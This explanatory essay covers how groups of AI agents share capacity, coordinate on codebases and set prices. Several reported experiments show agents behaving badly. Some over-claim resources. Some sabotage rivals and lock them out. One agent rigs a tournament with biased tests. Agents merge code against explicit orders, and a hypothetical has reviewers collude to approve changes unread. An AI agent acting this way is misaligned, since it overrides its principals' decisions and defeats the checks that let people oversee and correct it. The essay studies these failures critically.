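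In one condition, the software cut every request above 30 down to 30 but did not tell the agents the number. In another, the agents knew the cap. X counted a request as over-asking if the agent needed less than 30 but asked for exactly 30. Among self-interested agents, these requests rose from 0 of 256 with the hidden cap to 7 of 256 with the visible one. Among agents serving total welfare, they rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to treat 30 as a ceiling and ask only for what the task needed brought both counts to zero. The effect is real but small, since even in the worst case about 94% of these agents did not ask for the cap.

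One of the four models, GPT-4.1 Mini, showed a larger effect when there was no cap. Its self-interested agents never over-claimed, although the proportional rule gives them a reason to whenever capacity is short. When its agents were given the goal of total welfare instead, they over-claimed heavily, and average efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825. Some reasoned that serving the whole system justified requesting an amount that reflected the whole system's demand.

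Suppose each of our four agents needs 30 units, and one of them asks for 120 on behalf of everyone. The agent has the right goal, but the rule treats its request as a claim for itself, so it receives 57 units and the other three get 14 each. Because the agent can use only 30, about 27 units go to waste.

The table shows how the same model did under five rules when its goal was total welfare. The over-claim ratio measures how far requests exceeded needs.

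| Rule | Efficiency | Over-claim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.825 | 0.639 |
| Hidden cap | 0.958 | 0.022 |
| Visible cap | 0.903 | 0.071 |
| Visible cap and instruction to ask only for what is needed | 0.930 | 0 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.968 | 0.036 |

X presents this pattern, found only after the main analysis, as a hypothesis for a further study. It comes from a single small model, but it is a reason not to assume that well-meaning agents will share well whatever the rule.

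If caps apply to each agent, an owner can get more capacity by starting more agents. For example, if four owners run one agent each and one of them adds four more, that owner holds five of eight equal quotas, or 62.5% of the capacity. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) instead gives each owner an equal quota that all its agents share. With M owners, no owner can then get more than 1/M of the total, however many agents it registers. This works only if the operator knows who owns each agent.

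### Honest requests that emptied a reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, agents used too much electricity even though none could request more than it needed. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user with a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a night-time demand of 10 kWh. An agent could store its surplus in its own battery, give some to a shared reserve or cut its demand. At night, it could request from the reserve only what it still lacked after using its battery. If requests exceeded the reserve, all of them shrank by the same proportion, and the agents covered the rest from the electricity grid.

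Each agent was told to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. The agents were also warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce its future capacity, but they were not asked to preserve it or cooperate. They could not talk to each other and did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

The reserve was a renewable stock, like the lake, and it refilled fastest when half full. The four agents together fell short by 11 kWh a round. The experiment varied only the reserve's refill rate. The last column gives the reserve's average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level, across GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

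| Condition | Fastest possible refill per round | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 13.75 kWh | 0 |
| Refill equals demand | 11.00 kWh | 0 to 0.005 |
| Scarcity | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 to 0.355 |
| Greater scarcity | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 to 0.576 |

The first two rows are controls showing that the instructions alone don't make agents drain whatever they share. Under the greatest scarcity, requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.04 times the fastest possible refill for GPT, 1.11 times for Grok and 1.48 times for Gemini. This emptied or nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. As a result, the agents used over 93% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run. In another control, the reserve refilled quickly but demand was higher, and the agents drained that reserve too.

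The models could have avoided draining the reserve. A calculated planner that chose one policy for all four agents to benefit the whole group kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. So did four calculated selfish agents, as long as they weighted service in the next round at 95% of service in the current one. At 90%, the selfish agents drained the reserve about as badly as the real models did. The models behaved as if they were impatient, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could also explain the results. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but had no clear effect on the other two models.

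The planner and the selfish agents could choose only among fixed rules, such as always requesting a certain fraction of what they lacked, so neither calculation is a true optimum. Even so, the planner needed to find only one sustainable policy to show that the damage was avoidable. *Draining the Energy Commons* draws a parallel with computing pools where heavy use today leaves less for later. The parallel is weaker for an ordinary server, whose capacity returns in full every hour.

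### Servers left idle

Agents can also request the right amount of capacity from the wrong server. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could finish six jobs a round and server B could finish two. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 went to A. The ten that A turned away then all went to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. When the figures were hidden, most of the rejected agents stayed with A, so the jobs finished sooner.

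In the main experiment, server A broke down and recovered while a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Ezaki and colleagues showed the nine remaining agents a record of one successful job at A. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that had information that A could recover, all nine agents chose A, finished six jobs and left B idle. They could have finished eight jobs by sending two agents to B.

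Unlike with inflated requests, no agent gained from the crowding. With the other eight at A, an agent was certain to finish its job at B but had a 6 in 9 chance at A. The nine agents had the same information and reasoned alike, so they all chose A. If each had independently chosen A with a probability of three in four, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average instead of six.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) compares language-model agents with agents that decide by a weighted coin toss, each requesting capacity with a probability that matches average demand to supply. The language-model agents saw patterns in the random ups and downs of the last five to ten rounds. Since they tended to see the same patterns, their demand rose in the same rounds.

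Ezaki and colleagues found a remedy that needs no manager. They gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. When the agents in a group had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests over both servers and finished more jobs than when all the agents had the same number. Like the labels that helped identical agents divide up the lake, the numbers gave the agents a way to act differently from one another. They don't establish whose job should go first.

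### What a price adds

In the earlier example, four agents each need 30 of 100 units. Suppose a unit is worth 4 credits to the first agent, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the fourth. Equal shares of 25 produce a total value of 250, while serving the agents in order of value produces 280. A price of 1 credit per unit also produces 280, and nobody needs to know all four values. The first three agents buy 30 units each, and the fourth, for which a unit is worth exactly its price, buys the last 10.

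| Value of a unit to the agent | Equal shares | Price of 1, ample budgets | Price of 1, first agent has 15 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| **Total value** | **250** | **280** | **235** |

The last column shows how much the market's performance depends on budgets. If the most valuable agent has only 15 credits, the market does worse than equal shares, and that agent needs at least 20 for the market to match them. A price reflects what agents are willing and able to pay, so it is a good guide to value only if whoever set the budgets already had a rough idea of where the value was.

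The comparison also needs a common currency, because the 4 and the 1 can only be added meaningfully if they measure the same thing. A company can issue credits and decide what they are for. Separate owners can use real money, but then a rich owner with a trivial task can outbid a poor owner with an important one.

Agents must also bid truthfully. If each pays what it bids, the first agent should bid just above 1 instead of 4, and it may lose units if it guesses wrong. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism removes this incentive by charging each agent for the value it takes away from the others. Without the first agent, the fourth would get 20 more units, worth 1 each, so the first agent pays 20 credits. Its bid affects whether it gets the units but not what it pays for them, so it has no reason to lie. The charge of 10.8 for an extra agent among the ten companies followed the same principle.

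Even an honest agent has to know what the capacity is worth to it. *MarketBench* (2026) treats this as an ability that researchers need to test, because an agent can bid sensibly for a task only if it can predict its own cost and chance of success.

Another option, called the Kelly mechanism, keeps the proportional rule but makes each agent pay what it bids, so inflating a request costs money. An agent that submits a tenth of all the money bid gets a tenth of the capacity. The result is efficient if agents ignore their own influence on the price, but up to a quarter of the possible value can be lost if they take it into account. For example, if the whole capacity is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to another, strategic bidding gives the first agent two-thirds of it and the second one-third. The total value is then 1.67, compared with 2 if the first agent got everything.

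*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested the Kelly mechanism with agents based on Gemini Pro. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. In a game where the whole capacity was worth 2 to each of two agents, the equilibrium was for each to bid 0.5 and make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each would make 0.9. Yao and colleagues then told the agents that lowering their bids together would save money, and advised them to punish a rival that bid high, after which bids fell sharply.

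Yao and colleagues regard this as cooperation that improves social welfare. It does benefit the bidders, but each agent still receives half the capacity, so the whole gain comes out of the operator's revenue. This is price-fixing by buyers, and it hides how scarce capacity is, whereas free requests exaggerate the scarcity. In larger groups, the agents failed to coordinate on low bids when they could see only the total of all bids, which suggests that an operator should keep individual bids private.

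### An economy inside one system

Harvard's Kempner Institute has gone furthest in using prices to organise agents. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), Qi, Su and colleagues describe a system in which agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task. The agents run on the same model but have different prompts, which specify when each one bids and what it does if it wins. At each step, the highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward its action earns.

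Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3, a verifier bids 4, and the finished answer earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 3 from the executor. The executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the verifier. The verifier pays 4 and receives the reward of 10. The planner makes a profit of 1 without receiving the reward, because it left the task in a state that another agent would pay more to take over.

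Agents also pay rent between tasks. The system replaces bankrupt agents with revised versions and makes new variants of the richest ones.

In the paper, the system gives each newcomer a bid slightly above the highest rival bid, so that it wins its first auction, and then freezes that bid for good. The bid is therefore not an estimate of value, and the question of truthful bidding doesn't arise. An agent can still change its wealth, which determines whether it survives. Once training ends, the payments stop and the frozen bids only determine who acts. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), the institute's own account of the project, instead describes agents that judge how well suited they are to a step and bid accordingly.

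On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9% across runs, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent on the same model. The group's best run improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. The group did better in finance, averaging 52.5% against the single agent's 45.0%. Removing the auction lowered the finance score by 4.5 points. When Qi and colleagues stopped replacing failed agents with amended ones, the average fell to 26.0%. Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding and revising agents, and only a little from the auction.

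Every agent in this economy also belongs to the same owner, who collects the final result. A market among rivals would have to let agents choose their own bids. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) does this and reports better accuracy than a model told to assign the work, at a similar cost. It also reports that PPO, a common training method, taught agents to bid too low as competition increased.

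### A town where prices hardly moved

Prices coordinate a group only if somebody changes them and others respond. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 agents. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and the software tracked all the money. Some agents owned businesses and could set prices and wages there.

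Regmi and colleagues compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with twelve times as many arrivals. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs, because more businesses made sales and each of them sold more. Wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owners changed the price of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on the town's menus, whether the town was busy or quiet. They used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 actions.

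Money given directly to agents also went mostly unspent. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and almost two weeks later they still had 96.7% of it. By two measures, they had spent 3% to 4% of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

Part of this comes from the design, in which menus started with fixed prices. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether simply reminding owners that they could raise wages or prices would have changed the outcome. Replacing the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with another changed every outcome they compared, so the figures describe one model in one town.

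If a server recalculates its price automatically, no agent has to remember to do it. But if agents don't spend their credits, the price will still fall below what the capacity is worth, and an operator who uses the price to measure demand will buy too little. Active trading doesn't guarantee good prices either. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that language-model agents came less close to the price at which supply meets demand than people did.

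### Who sets the budgets

In each of these markets, someone outside the market had already made the most important decisions. Setting a budget is a separate decision right, and it determines in advance much of what the bidding appears to decide. Qi and colleagues chose the starting wealth, the rent and the rewards in *Economy of Minds*. On the mathematics problems, multiplying the rent by ten, cutting the rewards to a fifth and quadrupling the rewards each lowered the average score. Regmi and colleagues chose who received the 5,000 rupees.

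Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested what happens when an agent holds a right of this kind. Six agents needed energy to keep running over 25 simulated days, and they could earn it by solving cybersecurity tasks, only three of which were available each day. The agents elected a leader. In six of the twelve runs, the leader assigned the tasks. In the other six, the leader was a figurehead and the software assigned the tasks at random.

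Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and inequality in tasks and energy rose with both model families Zhang and Shang used. But tasks went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days on average, and the longest any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. One candidate promised a supporter a task in return for its vote, won the election and gave all three tasks to others. It later admitted breaking the promise. When Zhang and Shang removed the need for energy in further runs, the agents still competed for the right to assign tasks.

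Inside a company, this right belongs to whoever sets the limits, as Uber did with its monthly caps. An employee who thinks a limit is wrong can appeal to a manager, but agents with different owners have no common manager to appeal to. They can pay with real money, in which case each owner sets its own agent's budget and nobody decides whether the division between owners makes sense. Or they can agree on an operator to issue credits, but then they need a way to check how the operator divides the credits.

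## Many agents working on one codebase

Agents can read the same code without interfering with each other, but their changes can conflict. Suppose one agent renames a function while another writes new code that uses the old name. Each change works on its own, but together they break the program, and an agent that made neither change may have to fix it.

Programmers usually coordinate work on a shared codebase with Git, a version control system. Each programmer works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the main version. Anyone with the right to merge can accept the proposal. If two requests change the same lines, Git reports a conflict and someone has to decide what to keep.

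A company that owns all the agents can give any agent or person the right to merge. It still has to work out how much organising the agents need and how much of it they can do themselves.

### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security bugs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all of them had the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported bug was new and real. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

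| | Agents sharing a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per bug | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Search area | anywhere in the projects | assigned parts of the core directories |
| Bugs that the other method missed | 254 | 9 |

The agents with the forum found three times as many bugs per token overall, but about half of those bugs were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. Inside the core directories, the agents with the forum found roughly 133 bugs, or one per 200,000 tokens, counting all 27 million of their tokens, including those spent elsewhere. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure.

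Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, because they had only 12 bugs in common. But the independent agents found just 21 bugs in total, so the forum group had found more than half of them. Adding the other 9 to the group's 266 would have raised the total to 275.

It is hard to tell how much of the group's success came from coordination, because its agents could also go wherever bugs seemed easiest to find and used four times as many tokens. A fairer comparison would give 45 agents the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum. The agents did behave like a group in some ways, since they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of bug.

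Bug hunting is also easy to share. If one agent overlooks a bug, the group misses only that bug, and the mistake doesn't affect the other agents' searches.

### When agents depend on each other's code

Anthropic next chose a task whose parts had to fit together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. They shared a forum and a repository containing the code and its history.

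Anthropic tried three prompts. The simplest told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified which teams to form, such as programmers, art directors and play testers. The third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that people could not keep up with.

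The choice of model mattered more, at least for how the agents handled each other's code. A group of 80 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups merged few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. With both models, the share of requests merged fell steeply as groups grew from 10 agents to 80.

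Some decline is to be expected even if every agent is equally careful. Suppose any two open requests have a 1% chance of conflicting. Each request then has about a 9% chance of conflicting with at least one other when 10 are open, and about a 55% chance when 80 are open.

Opening another request takes an agent little effort but makes a conflict more likely for every other agent with a request open. This is an externality, and a cap on open requests is one way to limit it. If each of 80 agents could have only two requests open, there could never be more than 160, and an agent at the cap would have to finish or withdraw a request before opening another. A merge queue can also help. It tests requests one at a time against the latest version of the code, so agents know whose change goes in first and who has to adapt.

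The newer models' simpler solution was to stay out of each other's files. Anthropic measured this with a "code sharing" score. Across the files an agent worked on, the score is the average proportion written by other agents, with more weight given to files the agent mostly wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18. An agent that shares no files scores 0.

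Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high share of merged requests and a relatively high code sharing score.

Anthropic treats the separation as a failure to work together, which is a little harsh. Human teams also assign parts of a codebase to owners so they don't have to negotiate over every line. The arrangement fails when a necessary change involves several owners' files and no owner makes it. Since even Sonnet 5's games were poor, the experiment doesn't show that more sharing would have produced better software.

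### Agents that have the same idea

Agents can also collide because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. These agents could have talked to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

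These duplicates mostly waste effort. The same tendency does more damage when the agents need a resource that can run out, as with the identical agents that all chose the same server. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of the agents' 2.4 million job requests.

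Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common practices, but says its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the underlying model is to collaborate. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers show that being able to communicate is not enough if agents don't use it to divide up the work.

Agents in real use will probably vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Anthropic still expects agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would.

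### Three agents with incompatible orders

The agents in the game experiment shared a goal. In another experiment, based on behaviour it had seen in real deployments, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and each started with no information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

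Each order was reasonable on its own. But an agent that installed its version in Rust might find that another agent had replaced it with one in TypeScript, and it could not know that the other agent was also following orders. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. This gave the agents real evidence of hostility, and they responded with more aggressive sabotage.

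Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four groups by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest did not end within the four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. Anthropic says this is because these two older models repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled most of their conflicts within two hours.

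The 98% refers only to how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models were often quick to lock others out, and concludes that being better at carrying out tasks doesn't necessarily make a model better at coordinating.

The agents could reach a truce once one of them realised that the others had different orders and meant no harm. They then left one another notes in the shared files, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a person to step in.

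In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents ran a tournament instead, comparing how well the program performed in each language. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents stopped following their original orders.

The tournament stopped the fighting, but it settled a question the agents had no authority to decide. Whoever ordered the Go version may have wanted it because the company's staff know Go, in which case speed is the wrong thing to test. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the agents had the right to carry out a decision, and they took over the right to approve one. Asking a person would have left the right to approve with the people who held it.

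If all three orders come from one company, someone who sees them together can prevent the conflict before any agent starts. If they come from three companies, there may be nobody who sees them all. A technical rule would do less than such a person could. For example, letting only one agent at a time change the program on the server would prevent much of the sabotage, but the first agent to arrive would win only because it was first.

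### Rules that a server can enforce

An operator can write a rule into the agents' instructions or build it into the system they work on. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) compares the two using Whelk, a software project where agents wrote most of the changes. In August, Grazier told his agents not to write comments in the code, and seven weeks later he found about 1,200 new ones. He also told them never to merge, but on 24 September one of them did. Four days later he changed the server's permissions so that agents could not merge. An agent that tries to merge now gets an error message, and none had merged anything by mid-November.

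This is one developer's experience, but it takes little evidence to show that a permission is more reliable than a request, because the permission works even if an agent forgets the rule or thinks the case is an exception.

Such rules can also replace some of a manager's work. In an early prototype by an engineer at Anthropic, a team of Claude agents shared a codebase with no agent in charge and no way to communicate except through the code. Each agent usually picked what seemed to be the next most obvious problem. Copies of a model are likely to pick the same one, so each agent locked its task, and Git forced any other agent that tried to claim it to choose a different task. Agents with different tasks still edited the same code, which caused frequent merge conflicts, but the engineer found that Claude could generally resolve them.

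A lock works because it depends only on whether somebody has already claimed the task, which the server can check. Many teams also require someone other than the author to approve a change before it is merged. A server can refuse to merge until a second agent has approved, but it can't check whether that agent read the code.

Two agents could therefore agree to approve each other's requests unread. Each would get its work merged sooner, the record would show that both had followed the rule, and the software's users would have to deal with any mistakes. If the rule required three approvals instead of one, the arrangement would only need more agents.

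Honest reviewers can also fail if they don't judge independently. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad changes. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated let through 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first, 20% get through, just as with one reviewer. Two copies of the same model probably fall somewhere in between.

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how readily agents go along with a group. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent that had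 all the facts was right almost every time.

The only reviewer to notice a flaw is in a similar position to the agent with the decisive fact. The operator can make it easier to speak up by having the server hide other reviews from each reviewer until it has submitted its own. This prevents copying, but it doesn't help if all the reviewers miss the same flaw. To catch that flaw, the operator needs reviewers that differ from one another, or tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

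### Flat teams and teams with a manager

Agents in a flat team decide among themselves who does what, while in a hierarchical team a manager assigns the work and often checks it. The manager can be another agent, as in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), where one agent plans a research project and creates others to search for information in parallel.

OpenAI similarly presented its multi-agent designs in 2025 with a lot of fixed structure and formal hierarchy. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* contrasts those designs with the company's newer agents, which create their own structure to suit the task. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Comparisons that used older models may therefore underestimate what a flat team can do.

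Agents may also organise themselves when their operator doesn't want them to. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* recounts the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents did this.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is the broadest controlled comparison here. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, a centralised team, a decentralised team and a hybrid of the last two. The study covers 260 configurations, six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It keeps the tools, prompts and computing budget constant so that differences in the results come from how the agents are organised.

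No arrangement was best for every task, and one that didn't suit the task made performance worse. More capable models did better on average under all five arrangements, so an operator with a weak team may gain more from a better model than from a different arrangement.

Anthropic's game experiment provides limited evidence for this comparison. Having a chief executive didn't noticeably improve the games, but Anthropic averaged the figures for merging and code sharing over all three prompts, so they don't show whether groups with a chief executive had fewer conflicts. The chief executive's authority also came from a sentence in the other agents' instructions, and Grazier's agents broke that kind of rule.

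Competitions between differently organised teams are even harder to interpret. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes a series of games that researchers from Y Combinator and Olam Labs ran with agents. In the strategy game Mindustry, OpenAI's GPT agents acted more like a hive, while Anthropic's Claude agents had a single leader and made decisions somewhat democratically. The GPT team won six of seven games, but the teams ran on different models, so the result may have little to do with whether a team had a leader.

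Teams without a manager can become bureaucratic too. The same researchers told 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building. After zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, the colony became cautious and never really prospered. Four agents once spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

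### How many agents to use

The best organisation also depends on the size of the team. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to talk, which is 28 for 8 agents, 120 for 16 and 3,160 for 80. If 80 agents deal only with a manager, they need just 80 connections. The software engineer Fred Brooks used the same arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later.

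*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for this effect in teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, because they divided up the work. In larger teams, coordination took up more of the effort and tokens per agent rose again.

A team of eight agents can use more tokens in total than a team of four, even if each agent uses fewer. In an invented example, 4 agents use 100,000 tokens each, 8 use 70,000 each and 16 use 90,000 each, for totals of 400,000, 560,000 and 1,440,000.

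| Agents | Tokens per agent | Total tokens | Extra tokens compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100,000 | 400,000 | – |
| 8 | 70,000 | 560,000 | 160,000 |
| 16 | 90,000 | 1,440,000 | 880,000 |

The team of eight uses the fewest tokens per agent, but the team of four uses the fewest in total to finish the application. The operator has to decide whether finishing sooner, or getting a better application, is worth another 160,000 tokens. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends weighing what one more agent adds against the resources it uses. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to building multi-agent systems, notes that adding agents changes the context each agent works with as well as the budget.

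The best group size for web applications does not indicate the best size for other work. The 45 bug hunters kept finding new bugs at a roughly constant rate, and Understanding AI reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve a single mathematical problem in a few days. Neither example shows that a smaller group would have been less economical.

### When a manager helps and when it becomes a bottleneck

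A manager is most useful when agents can't see how their tasks fit together. It can notice that three orders contradict each other, or that a change in one file requires a change in another. It can also combine facts that different agents hold. This matters because the single agent with all the facts did much better than most of the groups.

But a manager has to get those facts from the agents it manages, and some of their reports may be wrong. Anthropic tested something similar by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy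 fell to 62%.

A manager also has limited time. Suppose each worker takes an hour to do a task, and the manager needs three minutes to assign it and check the result. The manager can handle 20 tasks an hour, which keeps 20 workers busy. If the company pays for 60 more workers, the manager still handles only 20 tasks an hour, so no more work gets done.

The company could give out larger tasks. If each takes four hours and still needs only three minutes of the manager's time, one manager can keep 80 workers busy. But the workers' branches then stay separate for longer, so conflicts have more time to build up, and larger changes usually take longer to check. The company could also appoint four managers with 20 workers each, though someone would then have to coordinate the managers.

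The limit is tighter when the manager is a person. Whelk had 2,364 commits (saved sets of changes) in its first 108 days, or about 22 a day, and since 28 September only a human has been able to merge changes. One merge can include many commits, so Grazier may be able to keep up, but someone overseeing hundreds of agents would not. Open-source maintainers can face a similar queue of changes without any authority over the agents that submit them.

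A manager can save time by leaving routine matters to the server. Locks can assign tasks and automatic tests can reject changes that break the program, so the manager only has to deal with conflicting orders and changes that affect several agents' work. If the tests are poor, though, the server will let bad code through faster than a slow manager would.

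## Pricing agents that keep prices high

Most of the agents described so far did badly because they failed to coordinate. Agents that set prices for rival sellers can coordinate well, which raises the sellers' profits and makes their customers pay more. Economists use the term tacit collusion for rivals keeping prices above the competitive level by reacting to each other's moves, without any agreement. Sellers did this long before they had software, but software can watch a rival's prices constantly and respond within minutes.

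### How high prices hold without an agreement

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every round. If both choose the high price, each earns 10. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 18, while the other earns nothing. If both choose the low price, each earns 2. In a single round, a seller earns more with the low price whatever its rival does, so both choose it and earn 2.

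When the sellers meet every round, each can respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. A seller that undercuts then earns 18 in that round and 2 in each later round. Compared with keeping its price high, it gains 8 once and loses 8 every round after that.

Whether a seller gains by undercutting depends on how much it values future earnings. Let δ be the value today of earning 1 in the next round. Keeping prices high forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 18 + 2δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 the totals are 100 and 36, so the seller keeps its price high. At δ = 0.3 they are about 14.3 and 18.9, so it undercuts. The totals are equal at δ = 0.5, so high prices can hold if the seller values earnings in the next round at least half as much as the same earnings now.

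The sellers can keep prices high without communicating, as long as each sees the other's price and expects a cut to start a price war. Customers pay the extra 8 per seller but make no decisions in the game.

The threshold of 0.5 changes with the market:

| Market | Lowest δ at which high prices hold |
|---|---|
| The original example | 0.50 |
| The price war lasts two rounds, then high prices return | 0.62 |
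| The rival takes an extra round to react to a cut | 0.71 |
| Four sellers share the same total profits, and an undercutter still earns 18 | 0.76 |

The third row shows why fast software matters. The sooner a rival reacts, the less an undercutter earns before the price war starts.

Low prices in every round are also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the sellers are. The arithmetic shows that high prices can last once sellers expect them, but not that sellers will reach them.

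### Two algorithms that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing algorithms would keep prices high on their own by having two of them compete in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, were not designed to collude, and had no prior information about the market.

Both used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered only the pair of prices from the previous round. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price after each of the 225 possible pairs, or 3,375 estimates in all. After every round it updated one of them:

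new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the learning rate. If the old estimate is 50, the profit is 10 and the best next estimate is 60, then with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9 the new estimate is 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × (10 + 0.9 × 60) = 52.1.

At first the algorithms picked prices at random, then they increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment, they chose at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2% of the time after a million.

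Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' "profit gain", which is 0% if they earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist would. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. It was 85% in the main experiment, which they ran 1,000 times. In the worked example, if the competitive profit is 2 and the monopoly profit is 10, a gain of 85% would mean earning 8.8 a round.

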